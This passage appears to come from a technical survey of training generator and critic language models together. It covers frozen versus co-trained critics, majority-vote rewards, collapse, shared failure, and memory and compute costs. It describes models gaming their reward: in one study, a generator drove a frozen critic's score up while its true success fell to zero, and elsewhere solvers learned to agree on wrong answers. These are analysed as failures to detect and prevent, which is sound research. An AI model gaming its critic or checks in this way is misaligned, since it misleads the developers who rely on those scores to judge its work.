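Freezing the critic would prevent it from drifting, but the generator would keep changing. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), a frozen critic's score for the generator's answers rose from about 3 to over 80 between steps 250 and 1,500, while the true success rate on the same batch fell from 78% to 0%. A score of 3 already means about 95% confidence. Better frozen critics also failed, usually within a few hundred updates, unless the researchers refreshed them on the generator's own outputs. This is an extreme case, because the method passes the critic's gradient directly to the generator, so the generator gets exact information about how to raise the score.

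Even with less direct training, a frozen critic becomes less accurate. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a frozen verifier's error rate, counting both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, rose above 35% as the generator improved. Updating both roles lowered it. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% as the generator got stronger.

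*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* also suggests why a critic's advice goes stale. A stronger generator may no longer need the old advice, and may be able to follow advice that was once too difficult. The problem can take a while to appear. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), an agent learning to shop online did well at first with a frozen critic, but an agent whose critic kept training later overtook it.

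### A critic trained for the current generator

Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, measured how much an up-to-date critic can help. Their critic reads an agent's work partway through a task and writes advice, and it receives a reward if the agent then succeeds. The agent and critic start as separate copies of Qwen3-4B. The agent answers questions that need evidence from several passages, which it finds by searching either 20 supplied passages or Wikipedia.

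The researchers first froze the original agent and trained a critic to help it. In a second experiment, they trained the agent until it stopped improving, froze it, and trained a new critic to help it. They then tried both critics with the stronger agent.

| Agent | Critic | Supplied passages (%) | Wikipedia (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 21.6 | 10.4 |
| Original | Trained with the original agent | 46.9 | 21.1 |
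| Trained | None | 49.7 | 19.7 |
| Trained | Trained with the original agent | 51.7 | 24.4 |
| Trained | Trained with the trained agent | 63.6 | 23.4 |

With the supplied passages, the new critic raised the trained agent's success rate by 13.9 points, while the old critic raised it by only 2.0. The old critic had raised the original agent's rate by 25 points. The trained agent probably gained so little from the old critic because it had already learned, from its own training, most of what that critic's feedback would have added. Its higher starting point doesn't explain the small gain, since the old critic also added 9.3 points to Qwen3.8-27B, a larger model that succeeded 46.6% of the time without help.

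The new critic had no such advantage on Wikipedia, where it added 3.7 points and the old one added 4.8, a difference well within the margin of error. The new critic had trained only with supplied passages, while the old critic's Wikipedia result appears to come from a version trained on Wikipedia searches. A critic may therefore need to fit both its generator and the task.

These results support retraining a critic as its generator changes. But Polezhaev and colleagues always froze the agent while the critic trained, so they measured the benefit of fitting the critic closely to the agent without testing the main risk, which is that the agent adapts to the critic's habits. They also measured whether the critic's advice led to success, not how often the critic overlooked a wrong answer.

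The researchers point out that such a critic could stop being independent on a self-contained problem, such as an equation, because it could earn the most reward by solving the problem itself and giving the generator a solution to copy. The two models would still have separate weights, but the generator would copy any mistakes in the critic's solution. The researchers therefore recommend the method for tasks that require several steps and outside tools.

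### One teacher and one student, or several of each

*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) trained teachers and students together and varied how many models played each role. Teachers write short programming problems, students solve them, and a Python interpreter checks every solution. Each teacher and student is a LoRA adapter on the same frozen Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. If a share $\rho$ of the student's attempts succeed, the teacher's reward is $1 - \rho$, or zero if none succeed.

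When one adapter played both roles, it soon solved nearly all of its own problems, and by step 100 it was producing programs as simple as one that multiplies a number by three. Using separate adapters for the teacher and the student was enough to prevent this collapse. With four of each, the training system matched teachers with students of similar strength, and every ten steps it replaced the weakest quarter of each group with altered or combined copies of the best. Success rates then fell as teachers found harder problems and rose as students learned to solve them, with even larger swings when there were eight of each.

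The table shows the average accuracy of teachers and students on ten benchmarks, along with their results on one of the ten, LiveCodeBench, which uses recent programming-contest problems.

| Version | Ten benchmarks (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 38.8 | 14.3 |
| One adapter in both roles | 42.3 | 16.5 |
| One teacher, one student | 44.9 / 45.4 | 16.6 / 17.3 |
| Four teachers, four students | 44.9 / 45.5 | 27.1 / 27.4 |
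| Eight teachers, eight students (half the training) | 42.6 / 42.5 | 21.1 / 20.9 |

Separating the two roles raised the average by about three points. Going from one pair to four raised LiveCodeBench scores by ten points but lowered scores on several maths benchmarks, leaving the overall average unchanged. The result for eight pairs comes from 100 training steps instead of 200, so it can't show whether more pairs would help.

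The three-point gain is uncertain. The single-adapter scores that Creus Castanyer and colleagues quote in their text are mostly lower than those in their full results. The two sets of scores would be consistent if the full results average two runs, scoring about 40% and 44.5%, in which case the better run would nearly match the single pair of adapters. The pair also had twice as many trainable weights and twice as much training in total, because each of its adapters received as much training as the lone adapter.

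The teachers also did almost as well as the students, although they were trained to write problems rather than solve them. Separate adapters can therefore end up with very similar abilities. But two models with the same score can make different mistakes, so this doesn't show that their errors converged.

Training with several partners could make co-adaptation harder, because a habit that works with one partner may fail with another. RARO's store of old answers has a similar purpose. In PopuLoRA, however, the interpreter determines whether a solution is right, so a teacher and student can't earn rewards by agreeing on a wrong answer. PopuLoRA's results suggest that separation helps keep problems difficult, but they don't show whether it would keep a critic independent.

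### CoVerRL: one model that filters its own majority answers

Separate weights don't guarantee independence, and may not be necessary for it. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to generate and verify maths solutions without known answers, and found that it became better at catching its own errors.

They started from TTRL, which samples many answers to a question and rewards those that match the most common one. This works while the model's mistakes vary. Suppose that out of ten answers to the earlier equation, four are x = −3, one is the correct x = 3, and the other five are all different and wrong. TTRL rewards the four and gives the rest nothing, so the five other wrong answers get the right reward. If all ten answers later become x = −3, every reward is wrong. In a run with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of correct rewards fell from nearly 95% to about 80%. Pan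 and colleagues call this the consensus trap.

CoVerRL adds a check by the same model.

1. The model writes 32 solutions to a question, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label.
2. Under a verifier prompt, the model checks up to eight solutions that reached this answer. The program drops the question unless the model approves more than half of them.
3. For the remaining questions, the verifier earns a reward for accepting the most common answer and for rejecting the least common one, with equal numbers of each.
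4. When the verifier rejects a solution, the model tries to revise it and earns a reward if the revision matches the label.
5. One update trains the model on all these tasks.

During training, the share of wrong majority answers that the filter caught rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it still rejected only about 5% of correct ones. The share of wrong answers it missed directly measures shared failure, and that share fell even though both roles used the same weights.

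The verifier improved even though its training labels came from the same majority votes. Most of those votes were right, and the least common answers were probably nearly always wrong, so the verifier could learn what sound reasoning looks like and apply it to questions where the majority was wrong. It also improved on solutions from outside its own training. On a separate test of judging maths solutions, the Llama version's score rose from 58.6 to 70.0.

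CoVerRL's filter has a worthwhile but limited effect on the labels. Suppose the majority answer is wrong on 30% of questions. With the filter's initial catch rate, 26% of the remaining labels are wrong, and with the later rate, 18% are. Even then, half of the wrong majority answers get through, and training on them teaches the generator to repeat the error and the verifier to accept it, so the loop continues in a weaker form.

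| Model | TTRL (%) | CoVerRL, first answer (%) | CoVerRL, after revision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 33.0 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.4 | 33.2 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 43.8 | 45.8 |

These are averages over three maths benchmarks and one science benchmark, and the TTRL figures also allow for revision. The gain over TTRL depended on training the verifier. When Pan and colleagues left verification out of the updates, the smallest model's first answers on MATH-500 were right 64.6% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the full method and 65.1% for TTRL.

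In a similar combination of majority voting and self-checking, the verifier learned to reject nearly everything, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Such a verifier is useless, even though it shares no failures with the generator. Pan and colleagues attribute the collapse to unbalanced training examples, although this version also used a different training algorithm.

CoVerRL is good evidence that one set of weights can learn to catch more of its own mistakes. But Pan and colleagues didn't train a separate verifier on the same labels, so we don't know whether one would have caught more.

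### Does outside grounding matter more than architecture?

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) kept the architecture fixed and varied the outside information available during training. One model with two prompts wrote short Python programs and predicted their output.

The first was a filter on the training tasks. When on, the filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. The second was the source of the rewards. The solver earned a reward either for matching the program's real output or for agreeing with its other attempts. If $k$ of 16 attempts gave the same answer, each of those attempts earned $k/16$. The proposer's reward depended on the solver's failures, measured against either the real output or the proposer's own claimed output.

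They repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language whose programs always have a single, definite output. The table shows the model's accuracy after training. Before training, accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the tiny language.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python, filter on (%) | Python, filter off (%) | Tiny language, filter on (%) | Tiny language, filter off (%) |
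|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | 71 | 0.2 | 61 | 50 |
| Claimed output | Real output | Not tested | 0.6 | Not tested | 58 |
| Real output | Agreement | 67 | 0.2 | 63 | 38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | 67 | 0.7 | 60 | 18 |

Even rewarding the solver for agreement among its attempts worked well with the filter on, but every Python run collapsed without it. When the reward was agreement, the solver learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. Once all 16 attempts agree, GRPO gets no training signal and can't correct them. When the reward used the real output instead, the proposer began to write programs whose output varied from run to run, so the solver had no stable answer to learn.

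A more accurate proposer didn't solve the problem. With the filter off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the Python run collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used real outputs. Pu and colleagues think this proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made agreement easier for the solver. Basing one role's reward on real outputs may therefore help little if the other role can still earn rewards for shared mistakes.

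They conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. The tiny language is a partial exception, because rewards based on real outputs kept accuracy near its starting level even with the filter off. But the filter also uses outside information, since it runs each program. The experiment therefore compares two places to use outside information more than it compares using it with not using it. Tool-R0's filter keeps tasks whose stated answers the solver can reproduce, which is a weaker check because two copies of a model can give the same wrong answer.

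Grounding probably matters more than architecture, at least for avoiding collapse. Pu and colleagues' filter made the difference between 67% and less than 1% with one set of weights, whereas separating the roles in PopuLoRA gained about three points with the same outside check. These figures come from different tests, so the comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would train shared and separate models, each with and without the filter. An internal filter can also help, as it did in CoVerRL, although CoVerRL's training made only two passes through the questions and might have run into trouble later.

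Outside checks can also make errors that aren't independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied simple rule-based programs that compare a model's maths answers with known ones. Their errors tended to occur together on answers to the same question, with a correlation of 0.53. By the formula used earlier for panels of judges, eight answers then provide only as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent answers would, so GRPO can't rely on averaging such errors away. Some of the clustering may reflect harder questions, because Xin didn't separate the effect of question difficulty from that of answer format.

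### Measuring shared failure during training

Most of these studies don't measure whether two separate models trained together fail in the same ways. Some compare a critic's verdicts or a model's reward with the truth, while others only measure whether the system improves at its task.

| Study | Who judges the answers or gives advice | Evidence about shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| CoVerRL | The generator's own model, trained in both roles | Direct: share of wrong majority answers caught |
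| *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* | A verifier, frozen or updated | Direct, but combines wrong acceptances with wrong rejections |
| *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards* | A critic, frozen or refreshed | Direct: critic's score compared with true success |
| *Survive or Collapse* | Agreement among the solver's answers, in some runs | Direct for agreement: reward compared with accuracy |
| Polezhaev and colleagues | A separate critic, trained with a frozen agent | Indirect: task success |
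| PopuLoRA | A Python interpreter | Indirect: benchmark accuracy |
| *No More Stale Feedback* | A critic, frozen or trained with the agent | Indirect: task performance |

A developer who watches only benchmark accuracy can miss early signs that training is going wrong. Pu and colleagues trained both roles on rewards that needed no real outputs, and let some rejected programs through their filter. With 5% let through, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks grew from 16 points to 44. Accuracy on separate test programs didn't collapse until 40% were let through, and an average over several kinds of test held up even longer.

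One way to detect co-adaptation would be to train several generator–critic pairs from the same starting models, with different random seeds, and then swap the critics. If a critic accepts more of its own partner's wrong answers than equally capable critics from the other pairs do, the two have probably adapted to each other. If all the critics miss the same errors, the cause is more likely their common starting point or the difficulty of the problems.

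## What each arrangement costs

Training several pairs to test for co-adaptation would be expensive, and even one pair can strain a small group's budget. Sharing weights greatly reduces the memory needed for training but saves little on the tokens that the roles generate. How sharing weights affects memory and delay in the finished system depends on how the critic delivers its verdict.

### Memory in training

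Training a language model commonly takes 16 bytes of memory for every trainable parameter. The weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each in 16-bit precision. The optimizer, Adam, adds a 32-bit copy of the weight and two running averages, which take 4 bytes each. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues give this breakdown in *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on reducing training memory. A frozen weight needs only its own 2 bytes.

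For models with 7 billion parameters, this gives the following totals.

| Arrangement | Training (GB) | Use (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained in both roles | 112 | 14 |
| Frozen trunk, two adapters of 80 million parameters each | 17 | 14 |
| Trained generator, frozen separate critic | 126 | 28 |
| Two separate models, both trained | 224 | 28 |

These figures leave out two things that can take up a lot of memory: activations, which are the intermediate results stored during training to compute gradients, and the caches that models use while generating text. Training adapters still requires activations, because the gradient has to pass through frozen layers to reach the adapters. Training only a scoring head on top of a frozen trunk avoids storing most activations, since the gradient never enters the trunk.

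Many methods also penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point, which requires a frozen copy of the original. This copy adds 14 GB to the memory needed for a fully trained model. Two models trained from the same base can share one frozen copy, for a total of 238 GB, while two models from different families need one each, for a total of 252 GB. Switching off adapters restores the original model, so training with adapters requires no extra memory for a frozen copy.

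How much these differences matter depends on the hardware. An H200 GPU has 141 GB of memory, enough for the weights and optimizer of one fully trained 7B model but not two. Cai and colleagues trained their 7B version of RARO on 32 H100s, which have about 2,560 GB in total. A second model's 112 GB would have been about 4% of that. Sharing one model saved memory, but the same hardware could probably have held two.

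### What the adapters cost in practice

La Malfa and colleagues report the size of their adapters and the time per training step on three H200s.

| Model | Added parameters, rank 16 / 32 (millions) | Seconds per step, rank 16 | Seconds per step, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 50 / 100 | 55–65 | 62–68 |
| 7B | 80 / 160 | 82–90 | 110–115 |
| 14B | 125 / 250 | 132–144 | 168–192 |

La Malfa and colleagues don't specify whether their parameter counts cover one adapter or both, but the model's dimensions suggest both. An adapter of rank $r$ on a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns has $r(m+n)$ parameters. They adapt seven matrices in every layer, four in the attention block and three in the feed-forward block. For Qwen2.5-7B at rank 16, this comes to about 40 million parameters per adapter, or 80 million for the pair. The counts for the other two model sizes are also closer to two adapters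 than to one.

The 17 GB in the earlier table is therefore for the rank-32 version. At rank 16, the total would be about 15.3 GB, including only 1.3 GB for the adapters and their optimizer.

La Malfa and colleagues claim to reduce memory by up to two orders of magnitude. At 7B and rank 16, the number of trainable parameters falls by a factor of nearly 90, but the frozen trunk still has to be in memory. The total therefore falls from 112 GB to about 15 GB, a factor of seven, and activations would narrow the gap further. Their paper doesn't report measured memory for either method.

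The step times also lack a baseline, because the paper gives none for full training of a shared model. They do show that a run is practical, since 100 steps at 7B and rank 16 take about two and a half hours. Doubling the rank made steps about 30% slower at 7B and 14B, although it added only around 1% more weights. The extra arithmetic is too small to explain this slowdown. Adapters add many small multiplications that GPUs handle inefficiently, and the higher-rank models may have written longer texts, but the published times don't separate these causes.

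### A shared critic still has to write its critique

A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it reads or writes. A 7B generator therefore uses about 14 trillion operations to write a 1,000-token solution. A critic of the same size uses another 7 trillion to write a 500-token critique, whether or not it shares the generator's weights.

Sharing weights may avoid processing the solution twice. As a model processes text, each layer computes vectors called keys and values for every token, and the model caches them for use in processing later tokens. If the critic has exactly the same weights as the generator, it can reuse this cache and start from the end of the solution.

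To reuse the generator's cache, the critic also needs the same text before the solution. Each token's keys and values depend on everything before it, so a role prompt at the start ("You are a strict examiner") makes the cache useless. In $\text{RL}^V$, Sareen and colleagues put the verifier's question after the solution and use the probability that the model answers "Yes" as the score. This order lets the verifier reuse the cache and process only a few extra tokens.

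An adapter usually prevents the generator and critic from sharing a cache. La Malfa and colleagues' adapters change the matrices that produce the keys and values, so each role needs its own cache. Adapting only the feed-forward matrices wouldn't help much, because a change in one layer alters the input to every layer above it. Activated LoRA is an exception. Its adapter switches on only after a chosen point in the text, so the cache for the earlier text stays valid. La Malfa and colleagues' published configuration has an option for this, but they left it off.

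The next table compares several critics of the same 1,000-token solution, ignoring the problem statement and any long instructions.

| Critic | Operations (trillions) | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, same weights, reuses the cache, writes a critique | 7 | 500 |
| 7B, separate model or adapter, writes a critique | 21 | 500 |
| 7B, separate model or adapter, gives only a score | 14 | 0 |
| 7B, same weights, reuses the cache, answers "Yes" or "No" | 0.2 | 1 |
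| 1.5B, separate model, writes a critique | 4.5 | 500 |

The small separate critic needs fewer operations than the shared one, even though it has to process the solution from the beginning. An adapter can't reduce the operations this way, because the critic still has to run the whole trunk for every token. But a small critic may miss more errors, as the smaller critics in Song and colleagues' experiment often did.

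The number of operations is also a poor guide to delay. A GPU can process 1,000 input tokens in parallel but has to generate output tokens one after another. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token critique adds ten seconds before the user sees a checked answer, whether or not the critic shares the generator's weights. Producing only a score takes a small fraction of that time.

### What a training step costs with a critic

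Cai and colleagues measured what a critic adds to training by comparing RARO with ordinary reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer. Both used the same hardware and rollout settings.

| Task | Program checks answers (seconds per step) | RARO (seconds per step) | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 270 | 310 | 15% |
| DeepMath | 250 | 330 | 32% |

They give these figures to show that training a critic doesn't double the training time, and they credit the shared model and mixed batches for the modest overhead. But the baseline has no critic, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. Two separate models would have to write the same answers and verdicts. Training them might take longer if one waited while the other trained, or less time if they ran in parallel on different GPUs.

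The extra time per step also understates the extra time for the whole run. On Countdown, RARO needed more steps than ordinary training because its critic first had to learn to tell good answers from bad. If it also needed 50% more steps on DeepMath, where each step took 32% longer, the whole run would take nearly twice as long.

Sareen and colleagues' verifier takes fewer resources to train because it reuses the generator's labelled solutions and writes no critiques. They gave their method and its baselines equal training time, about three hours on four A100 GPUs for most runs. When the generator and verifier shared weights and were trained with GRPO, putting more emphasis on the verification objective raised verification accuracy from about 50% to 80% but lowered the same model's problem-solving accuracy from about 54% to 35%. With Leave-One-Out PPO, problem-solving accuracy was highest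 at an intermediate emphasis and then declined only slightly. A developer who shares weights to save memory may therefore need extra training runs to find the right balance, which would offset some of the saving.

### Memory when the system is in use

After training, a second 7B model takes another 14 GB of memory, while two adapters of 80 million parameters each take about 0.3 GB. Sareen and colleagues point out that a separate verifier may force a developer to use a smaller generator if both must fit on the same hardware.

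A second model also leaves less room for caches. Qwen2.5-7B stores about 57 kilobytes of cache per token, so a 4,000-token conversation takes 0.23 GB. On an 80 GB GPU, one model leaves 66 GB free, enough for about 290 such conversations, while two models leave 52 GB, enough for about 230. The system can therefore serve about a fifth fewer users at a time, before allowing for the critic's own caches.

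This drawback matters less to a developer who already runs many GPUs and can give the critic its own. The generator can then start on the next problem while the critic checks the last one. Sharing weights is much more attractive to someone running both roles on a single machine.

### Would more samples be a better use of the compute?

A critic should be compared with other ways of spending the same compute. Let the generator write $S$ solutions of $T_g$ tokens each, and let the critic write $V$ critiques of $T_c$ tokens for each solution. If the two models have $N_g$ and $N_c$ parameters, the total cost of writing is about

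$$2S\,(N_g T_g + V N_c T_c)$$

If the generator and critic are the same size and their texts are the same length, producing eight solutions with one critique each takes as much compute as producing 16 solutions without a critic. With 32 critiques per solution, it takes as much compute as producing 264 solutions. The developer could instead generate 264 solutions and take the most common answer.

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compares majority voting with verifiers that write out their reasoning. For most practical compute budgets, majority voting was more efficient. The verifier needed up to eight times as much compute to match voting, and considerably more to beat it. With a verifier, the best way to use a larger budget was to increase the number of solutions faster than the number of critiques.

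Critics that only give a score can do much better because they use little compute. Oh and colleagues had a diffusion model write four answers to each problem, then compared majority voting with picking the answer that their verifier, DiVR, scored highest.

| Method of choosing among the same four answers | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Countdown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 68.7 | 24.6 | 33.7 |
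| Majority vote | 75.7 | 28.8 | 38.2 |
| DiVR's verifier | 82.2 | 34.2 | 49.2 |
| Perfect choice | 85.4 | 43.4 | 49.8 |

On GSM8K, writing an answer takes up to 128 passes through the network and scoring it takes one, so the verifier added about 1% to the compute. Voting is at a disadvantage with four answers because they often all differ. But generating a fifth answer would have taken far more compute than scoring the four, and it probably wouldn't have closed the six-point gap between voting and the verifier.

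A better critic can even reduce total compute, because the system rewrites less good text when the critic raises fewer false alarms. Oh and colleagues compared different scores for deciding which parts of an answer to regenerate. Their full verifier used 2.1 times as much compute as a single answer, while the version without an adapter used 3.1 times as much and the generator prompted to judge itself used 3.6 times as much. Both alternatives were also less accurate. The developer can also adjust compute by changing the score below which the system regenerates text. Raising this threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased compute on GSM8K from 1.8 to 2.6 times that of a single answer, while accuracy stayed between 77.5% and 79.2%.

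Sareen and colleagues also found that, on MATH-500, their trained verifier needed 8 to 32 times less compute at test time than the same kind of model prompted, but not trained, to judge its own solutions. This shows the value of training the judge, which a developer could also do with separate weights.

### A larger model or a longer answer

A single larger model may be a better use of compute than a small generator with a critic. In a rough comparison from Cai and colleagues' RARO results, a 3B model reached 57.9% on DeepMath when it wrote 16 answers and chose among them in a knockout tournament. A 7B model reached 57.8% with one answer.

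The 3B model wrote 16 answers and 60 verdicts, four for each of the tournament's 15 matches. If a verdict is as long as an answer, this takes about 33 times as much compute as the 7B model's single answer. The 16 answers alone take about seven times as much. The smaller model needs less than half the memory, but a developer with enough memory for the larger one should use it here.

Another option is to let one model write for longer. Doing so removed much of the advantage of Zeng and colleagues' evaluator loop, so part of the apparent benefit of a second role came from the extra tokens.

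### Comparing the architectures on one budget

Singhi and colleagues compare ways of dividing compute between solutions and critiques, and Oh and colleagues compare ways of choosing among answers. None of these equal-budget comparisons shows how many weights the roles should share.

Sareen and colleagues found that their shared verifier was about as accurate as a separate one trained on solutions from the same run, which suggests that a second model would have added little accuracy for the extra memory it needs. A shared trunk with a separate scoring head did worse than the fully shared model at both solving and verifying. But these comparisons used one small model and one training algorithm, and the roles were cooperative.

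For opposed roles, RARO allows a comparison at equal memory, though Cai and colleagues don't make it. Two 1.5B models need about as much memory for their weights and optimizer as one 3B model. The two 1.5B models scored 39.4% on DeepMath, whereas one 3B model in both roles scored 49.1%. The gap is more than three standard errors, judging by the variation between test problems. But the 3B model uses twice as much compute per token, so giving the two smaller models twice as many rollouts would be a fairer test of whether the second set of weights is worth the memory it takes.
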